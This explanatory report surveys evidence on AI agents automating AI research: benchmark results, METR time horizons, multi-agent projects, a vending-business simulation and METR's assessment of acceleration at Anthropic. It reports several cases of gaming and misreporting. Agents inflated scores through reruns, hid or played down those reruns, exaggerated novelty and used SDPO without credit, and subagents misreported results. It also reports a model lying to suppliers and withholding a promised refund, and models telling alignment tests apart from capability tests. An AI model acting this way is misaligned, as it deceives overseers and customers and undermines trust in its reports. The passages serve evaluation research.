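Most early tests of AI research skills were engineering problems with automatic scores. RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on seven such problems. Many of these tests have since become too easy for agents. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 455* that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, which is close to the practical maximum because benchmarks contain some errors. PostTrainBench, in which an agent trains a small model to do better on a set of questions, left more room for improvement. But Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months.

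Agents have also done well in the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat a human baseline. In a later experiment, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access, because earlier agents might have relied too much on other people's entries. Some models were much better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. None found a fundamentally new method, and the winning changes all resembled published ones.

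*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most impressive result of this kind. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in another model. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the model's scores on safety benchmarks to improve the method. The best of the agents' methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

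The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not used, so the agents had not just fitted their methods to the tests. But eight hours leaves a person little time for trial and error, and the benchmarks had already defined success.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI combines several tests in an index of how well its models can help to improve AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* lists the tasks as debugging research systems, optimising kernels and training methods, running experiments, and improving another model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes five tests of these kinds:

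- Debugging. The model looks for the causes of 41 problems in OpenAI's own experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve.
- Kernels. It writes fast, correct kernels for OpenAI's own hardware.
- Pretraining. It shortens the training of a small language model on one chip. The score is the share of the training time it removes, and the best human solution removes about 72%.
- Further training. It has five hours and one chip to improve a small pretrained model. It gets full marks for matching a version already trained to follow instructions.
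- Competitions. It tackles 72 machine-learning problems, mostly from public contests.

GPT-5.6 Sol's index score of 57.9% combines tests with different scoring rules, so it isn't the share of AI research the model can do. Readers also can't tell from the total which skills improved. Outsiders can't repeat the debugging and kernel tests, because these use OpenAI's private code and hardware.

The system card is more informative about the models' remaining weaknesses. In the further-training test, they often relied on a few familiar strategies, and when they reasoned for longer, they sometimes fitted their work too closely to the test. OpenAI also acknowledges that speeding up a small training run does not show that a model can design and operate a full-sized one. METR (2026) concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

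OpenAI has also announced that GPT-5.6 Sol successfully carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from fairly loose instructions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card does not mention this, so outsiders have little evidence for judging how much Sol contributed.

The index comparison covers only GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models, so it does not show how much later models have improved. OpenAI's overall ratings for self-improvement do cover later models. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached "High", the level below "Critical". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in November, while GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

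### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that required more originality. Agents had to invent a method of training language models that worked as well as SDPO, a recent human method they had never seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each started with a strong older method and had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to improve on it. They had no internet access and had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

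By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. For the same training time, it achieved only 15%. Sol seems to have got this gain by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is practically no improvement, according to Owen's full report of the same name (2026).

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Both models also exaggerated how new the methods were. Agents save a company much less time if its researchers have to check every result for problems like these.

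Newer models released before Epoch AI finished the study had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on part of SDPO. It searched the code for the name "SDPO" but did not credit the method in its write-up. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it could have invented such a method. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments, and Fable 5 could not match SDPO even when the researchers gave it the paper. So agents had trouble both thinking of a new idea and making it work.

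The test covers only one method, which Epoch AI chose after the method had already succeeded. Many human researchers given the same budget would probably also fail to invent something as good. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI used the limited version, the 2% may understate what Anthropic's models can do.

Even so, the agents' failure is notable because the task had a numerical score. Testing a training method takes more compute than checking a mathematical proof and gives a score that varies by chance, so an agent gets fewer attempts and learns less from each one.

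### Answering an open research question

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that have no automatic score. In their "shadow evaluations", an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper then grade the agent's answer. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was whether changes to a model's weights can control its personality traits. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model's predictions from tables of data have become less accurate on new data. Claude worked on each question for six days, with full internet access, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

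The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People repaired a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the research. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on the detector tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent working on personality traits chose five traits without a good reason and trained models on text typical of each. It measured success partly by counting words typical of the trait, which could make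 its control over the model look stronger than it was.

Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones. Their main weakness was that they stopped looking for new approaches too early. The agent studying traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had 110 hours left. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

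The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the authors later criticised. In response, the agents added caveats and made smaller claims, but kept the same basic design. Better feedback might therefore not be enough unless agents also learn when to start again.

Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents reported their failures honestly and gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may come from the models or the instructions, but Epoch AI had asked its agents to beat a score, which gave them an obvious number to inflate.

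Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, twelve of the collaborators estimated the chance of producing an acceptable paper, and their median answer was 30%. If that were the true success rate, two independent attempts would both fail about half the time. The reasons for failure are more informative than the number of failures, especially since GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when it attempted the detector question with a different scaffold.

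The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The original authors had much more than six days. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews so others can judge them, and the specific faults in the papers look serious regardless of who identified them.

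### How the newest models do

Some of the evidence behind these findings is already out of date. Kirgis and colleagues cited a board game at which leading models had not improved after 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 all improved substantially over 10 games. This matters because the agents in the shadow evaluations learned too little from failed attempts.

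The newest models still fall short on open-ended work. *FrontierML* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes a November test of five models on 25 machine-learning research problems. The agents had 12 hours and powerful chips, and had to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell below the target. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee.

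*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of only 12% on a benchmark covering 11 fields. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is just one of them, so the overall score is weak evidence about AI research. The best way to measure the newest models' progress would be to repeat the shadow evaluations or Epoch AI's experiment with a paper those models haven't seen, but none of these tests does that.

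### Could small gains be enough?

AI agents can now do most of the reading, coding, debugging and running of experiments, and can tune a method to improve its score. They are much less reliable at replacing an idea that has failed, choosing convincing evidence and judging how good their results are. These weaknesses may not prevent acceleration, because much of AI progress comes from small improvements.

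*An apple picking model for AI R and D* gives examples of progress from better execution and from new ideas. An AI system made a kernel used in the protein-prediction program AlphaFold more than 15% better than the best human versions. Experts described its strategy as similar to that of the best people, "but executed better". In the nanoGPT speedrun, a new human-designed learning rule called Muon cut training time by 21%. About 23 improvements of 1% would have had the same effect, so small gains can make up for a missing idea if there are enough of them to find.

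Suppose small gains make up 80% of progress and new ideas 20%, and agents make the small gains arrive ten times as fast. If the two kinds of progress add up, total progress is 8.2 times as fast, even though the agents contribute no new ideas. The speed-up is smaller if every project needs both. If a project spends 20% of its time on finding an idea and 80% on engineering, making the engineering ten times as fast makes the whole project only about 3.6 times as fast.

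This speed-up might not last, though, because agents might use up the small gains faster than people supply new methods to refine. Small gains also might not matter most. Gundlach and colleagues studied algorithmic progress and found that the switch to transformers alone accounted for most of the gains they could explain.

In a comment on Import AI, Clark concedes that there is little evidence of AI producing the rare insights that change a whole field. He argues that progress in engineering alone would lead to faster companies that need less labour. People whose agents do the engineering can also spend more time on ideas and test more of them. Research could therefore become much faster even if agents have no deep ideas of their own. But the speed-up would keep growing only if small gains remained plentiful or agents got better at the parts of research they now do badly.

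## How long and complex a project can AI systems carry through?

An agent that can do every part of a project may still fail to finish the whole. METR's time horizon, the most widely used measure of how long a task agents can complete, is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. By November 2026, the longest time horizon for a public model was 27 hours. Agents have also built programs that would take a person months, but mostly when they had a detailed specification and tests to check the result.

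### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. Human reviewers check any run that looks like cheating.
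3. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the agent's chance of success is 50%.

The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person that long. The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, adds that its chance of success reached 80% for tasks of 25 minutes. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, those two points imply that GPT-5 should complete about 36% of tasks twice as long as its time horizon.

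These percentages are averages over very different tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest.

### From one hour to 27

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes. By early 2026, METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that only 19 of its tasks took people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least once. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a test can't show where a model's limit lies unless it includes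 some tasks the model fails.

METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, for models released since 2019.

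The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. METR treats its figures for how long tasks take humans as exact, although some are based on a few attempts or a guess. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human testers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from each other, every time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

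A tenfold rise in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the progress before 2025 look faster than it was, but it doesn't account for the rise since then.

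The more serious reservation is that METR's tasks are much tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and a definite measure of success. The people METR times are also as new to the task as the agent. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. A program that passes its tests may also be unusable for other reasons. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of the recent agents' code changes that passed a standard test.

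Some of METR's new tasks require judgement. In one, models had to design tests of AI that METR's researchers would want to use. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But they rate the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as borderline acceptable at this work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly inadequate. So models' judgement seems to be improving too, from a much lower level.

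### Working time and planning horizon

A 27-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 27 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so one might finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon. Another might run for a week and achieve nothing. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one, so a model that solves 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems has still only done one-hour tasks.

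A time horizon is also different from a planning horizon, which is how far ahead a system considers the consequences of its choices. Advising someone on which tree to plant takes ten minutes but may require thinking 50 years ahead. Fixing a complicated program can take days, yet an agent may get through it by reacting to one error message after another. The rise in time horizon from one hour to 27 is therefore good evidence that models are becoming more skilled, but it is not evidence that they consider consequences further ahead.

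### When half the time is not enough

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate from a worker. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, as Ord first proposed, the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% one, and the 99% time horizon is about a seventieth. A model with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours would then have a time horizon of 8.7 hours at 80% reliability and 23 minutes at 99%.

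Measured values are even lower. The table compares them with Ord's model. Its last row comes from work that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents.

| Agent and tasks | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon under constant risk | 80% time horizon from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR's tasks | 2.3 hours | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, METR's tasks (first estimate) | 14.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 1 hour |
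| OpenAI's agents, October 2026 | about 2.2 hours | 43 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The gap for Opus 4.6 is so large that measurement error probably explains part of it. METR later lowered its estimate from 14.5 hours to about 12. Commenters on the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figures for several recent models, and one reported that some METR staff agreed.

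METR does not publish a 99% time horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and one faulty task could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, while assuming a constant risk of failure gives two minutes. Neither estimate is reliable, but both are far shorter than the model's 50% horizon of about two hours.

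The figures for OpenAI are rough calculations from success rates the company published in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Fitting a curve like METR's to these rates gives a 50% time horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months. The 80% time horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

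Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison and finds that extrapolations from METR's results overestimate the 80% time horizon on real work by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. These factors are less certain than they look, because the 80% time horizon at OpenAI lies far below the two ranges of task length used here, and an agent cannot reach 80% if many of its assignments are impossible or unclear. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents during the year. Still, OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' assignments than on METR's original tasks, which supports the basic finding.

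Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Success rates also matter for interpreting OpenAI's September announcement that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that completes 35% of day-long tasks can sometimes do several days' work, but someone has to check which attempts succeeded.

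### Programs built by teams of agents

Agents have completed some projects far longer than their time horizons suggest they could. According to Cotra, this is because long projects are often bundles of shorter tasks. Five people couldn't usefully split the job of fixing one bug, because each step depends on the last. A project that would take one person a month is easier to divide, and one that takes several years of work almost has to be divided.

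In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. They produced a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for about $20,000, and it could compile Linux, the operating system that runs most servers.

The agents worked without a leader. Each one claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the program, and merged its changes when it finished. The agents began each of their nearly 2,000 sessions with no memory of the others, so they kept notes on their progress and on approaches that had failed.

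This worked well while the agents had hundreds of small tests to pass. Compiling Linux was a single large test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved the problem by having an established compiler handle most of the files, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files among the rest. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and he could not get the agents to fix several remaining faults.

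The coding company Cursor had similar trouble when it set hundreds of agents to build a web browser. At first the agents were equals who reserved parts of the work in a shared file. They held these parts for too long, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. They also avoided difficult jobs. Cursor then made some agents planners, who created tasks, and others workers, who only carried them out. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week. The browser displayed simple pages mostly correctly but was far below the standard of a commercial one.

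Cotra thinks agents may already have a time horizon of more than 100 hours on projects as well specified as these. A C compiler is an unusually favourable case, since the language has a published standard and agents can check their results against existing compilers. Most companies do not have such a complete description of what they want.

If every long project could be divided this way, agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Managers would assign the pieces, workers would complete them, and good records would replace a shared memory. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. The compiler project supports this doubt, since Carlini, not the agents, found a new way to divide the work when they got stuck. But agents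 are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people would, so better organisation may remove some of the difficulty.

### A simulated year in business

Running a business is harder to divide into separate tasks, because early decisions about suppliers and prices affect later results. In Vending-Bench 2, a test from Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. The full history doesn't fit in the model's context window, so the model has to rely on notes.

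In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in business for the whole simulated year and finished with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The result was still a large improvement over the original version of the test a year earlier, when some models misread a delivery date and never recovered. After deciding to close the business, one model tried to report the simulation's continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

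Agents have also done unattended research for days without losing track of the task. AIDE² ran for eight days, although a fixed program determined its next step. In the six-day test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents failed because of poor strategy rather than because they forgot their research questions.

### Do agents have aims that outlast the task?

The compiler project lasted two weeks, but no agent needed a goal that lasted that long. Each session worked on the next unsolved problem and then ended. The tests, the notes and Carlini's instructions kept the project going, much as Drexler would expect of a system of limited services. The agents in the test by Kirgis and colleagues are also unlikely to have had a hidden drive to gather resources, since they stopped with more than half of their money unspent.

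The vending machine simulation provides more evidence of persistence. Andon Labs told the models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund, decided not to pay it, and lied to suppliers to get lower prices. A model can pursue an aim through a long series of decisions and use methods that most owners would forbid. But Andon Labs assigned the aim, which lasted only until the end of the simulated year.

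Stronger evidence would be an agent that pursued the same unassigned goal in several unrelated tasks, or kept working towards a goal after its owner had cancelled it. Nobody reported either behaviour in the compiler, browser or vending experiments, but none of them was designed to look for it. Tests that do look for unwanted aims are becoming harder to trust, because a model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than it otherwise would. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, researchers had agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart.

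An aim could also outlast a task without being stored in the model's weights. Agents on long projects read notes from earlier sessions and treat them as guidance. If an agent wrote down a mistaken goal in one session, it might pursue that goal in later sessions for weeks. People can read and correct the notes, which is much easier than finding a goal among billions of weights.

### How soon could agents do a year's work?

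A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the current 27 hours, so reaching it would take about 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, public models would reach that length in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

When AI systems will reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours depends on the success rate required and the tasks measured. If the 80% time horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, reaching 2,000 hours at 80% reliability takes about 8.5 doublings, or 31 months. On OpenAI's own work, the 50% time horizon is 2.2 hours and seems to have doubled about every five months. At that rate, it would reach 2,000 hours in about four years.

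The doubling time could also change. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed to companies rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, and says this growth cannot continue once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their total computing power. The post predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results show no such slowdown, but if the doubling time returned to seven months now, a time horizon of 2,000 hours would be about three and a half years away. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* says the evidence of faster progress comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, so other work may not follow the same trend.

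Progress could also be faster than the extrapolation. AI might speed up the research that improves it, or teams of agents might learn to divide long projects so well that length hardly matters. In March 2026 Cotra guessed that time horizons on tasks like METR's older ones would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

Measuring a time horizon of 2,000 hours would be very difficult. METR would have to pay people to spend a year on each task, or estimate how long the task would take them. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested using the time a large team would need instead, since few projects require one person to work alone for a year.

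## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is very probably already speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. METR examined the company for eleven weeks in 2026 and concluded that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic was also adding chips and researchers, so the doubling doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without these additions.

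### What the companies' own figures measure

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This share doesn't show whether research sped up, because research would be no faster if engineers would otherwise have written the same code just as quickly.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which comes closer to a measure of speed. The company says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code without accounting for their quality.

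Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of research, because the company would hardly have assigned someone to them for that long. People also have to review much of the new code, and Anthropic reports that this has become a bottleneck.

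In September Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its research. This figure is also a share of the work, not a measure of speed. If Claude did that 26% without taking any of people's time, and they spent all their time on the rest, the company would do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much research. The true gain could be larger, because people also use Claude in the research they lead, or smaller if Claude leads the less important projects. When OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" the same month, it described what its agents can do but not how much sooner the next model will arrive.

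Anthropic's comparison of models with human researchers is good evidence that newer models have better research judgement than older ones, but not that they have better judgement than researchers. Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

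### From more code to more research

Even if coding is only part of research, eight times as much code could make a large difference. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents alone have more than doubled the work each Anthropic researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree.

Suppose research output depends on code with a weight of one third and on the rest of a researcher's work with a weight of two thirds. Eight times as much code would then double research output (8^(1/3) = 2) if the rest of the work stayed the same. If the weight on code were one half, it would multiply research output by about 2.8.

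Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If Claude uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold. With a weight of one third, research output then rises 1.6-fold. The calculation therefore makes a substantial speed-up plausible but can't replace a direct measurement.

### Why self-reports are unreliable

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true increase was somewhat smaller, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

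In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, although they had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

The trial tested models that are now far out of date, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps today. METR (2026) collected new data and thought developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. But many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so those who still took part may have been those who gained least from it. The earlier trial is still a good reason to be careful with surveys, because its participants were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

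The wording of the question matters too. An employee who finishes a piece of code in a quarter of the time might answer "four times", even if the overall speed-up is smaller. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a stricter definition. Under it, a fourfold speed-up means that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

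In May, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

An experiment can avoid these problems by measuring results instead of opinions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

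This is better evidence than a survey, but it compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The task also has an exact score, so researchers might gain much less on work that doesn't have one, such as deciding what to study next.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined how fast Anthropic's models are improving, rather than how much faster individual researchers work.

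Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the investigation. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

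The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
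| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two at the old pace. Most of the METR team agreed on a figure of about two, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

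### How certain is the doubling?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. The harder the hardest tasks are relative to the others, the more progress recent models' scores represent. Different assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

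Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. The figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

Other evidence makes a lasting change more likely. The data from released models alone could show a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump no longer explains the data once the newest unreleased models are added. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. METR had these models' scores but did not test the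 models itself.

The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so a doubled rate of improvement on it need not mean that research judgement or business skills are improving twice as fast. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. That would make Anthropic's version more relevant to whether AI can help build its successor.

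The public also can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR's overall judgement may therefore have more support than its published figures show, but readers can't verify this.

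In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's private estimate was only just below 2, and that METR calculated a similar speed-up, 1.97, from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

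METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called the estimate very uncertain. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times that level.

Factors other than AI also contributed to the speed-up, especially at first. METR thinks they probably played a large part in late 2025, and Brinsa reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. But another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

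METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But training compute is separate from the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute as well. If Anthropic did so in proportion to how much AI raised their productivity, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

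The reasoning relies on a formula in which software progress depends on research labour with a weight of 0.55 and on computing power for research with a weight of 0.45. If both rise threefold compared with their earlier trends, progress becomes three times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it only 3^0.55, or 1.8, times as fast, which accounts for 0.8 of the total increase of 2, or about 40%.

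An explanation of why progress sped up could reasonably credit AI for the extra computing power too, since Anthropic would have had less reason to use it without better AI. But the extra computing power has to count as an outside input when we ask whether progress could keep accelerating on its own, because someone must supply the chips.

### From twice the progress to ten times the uplift

If AI has doubled a company's progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this speedup at roughly tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps.

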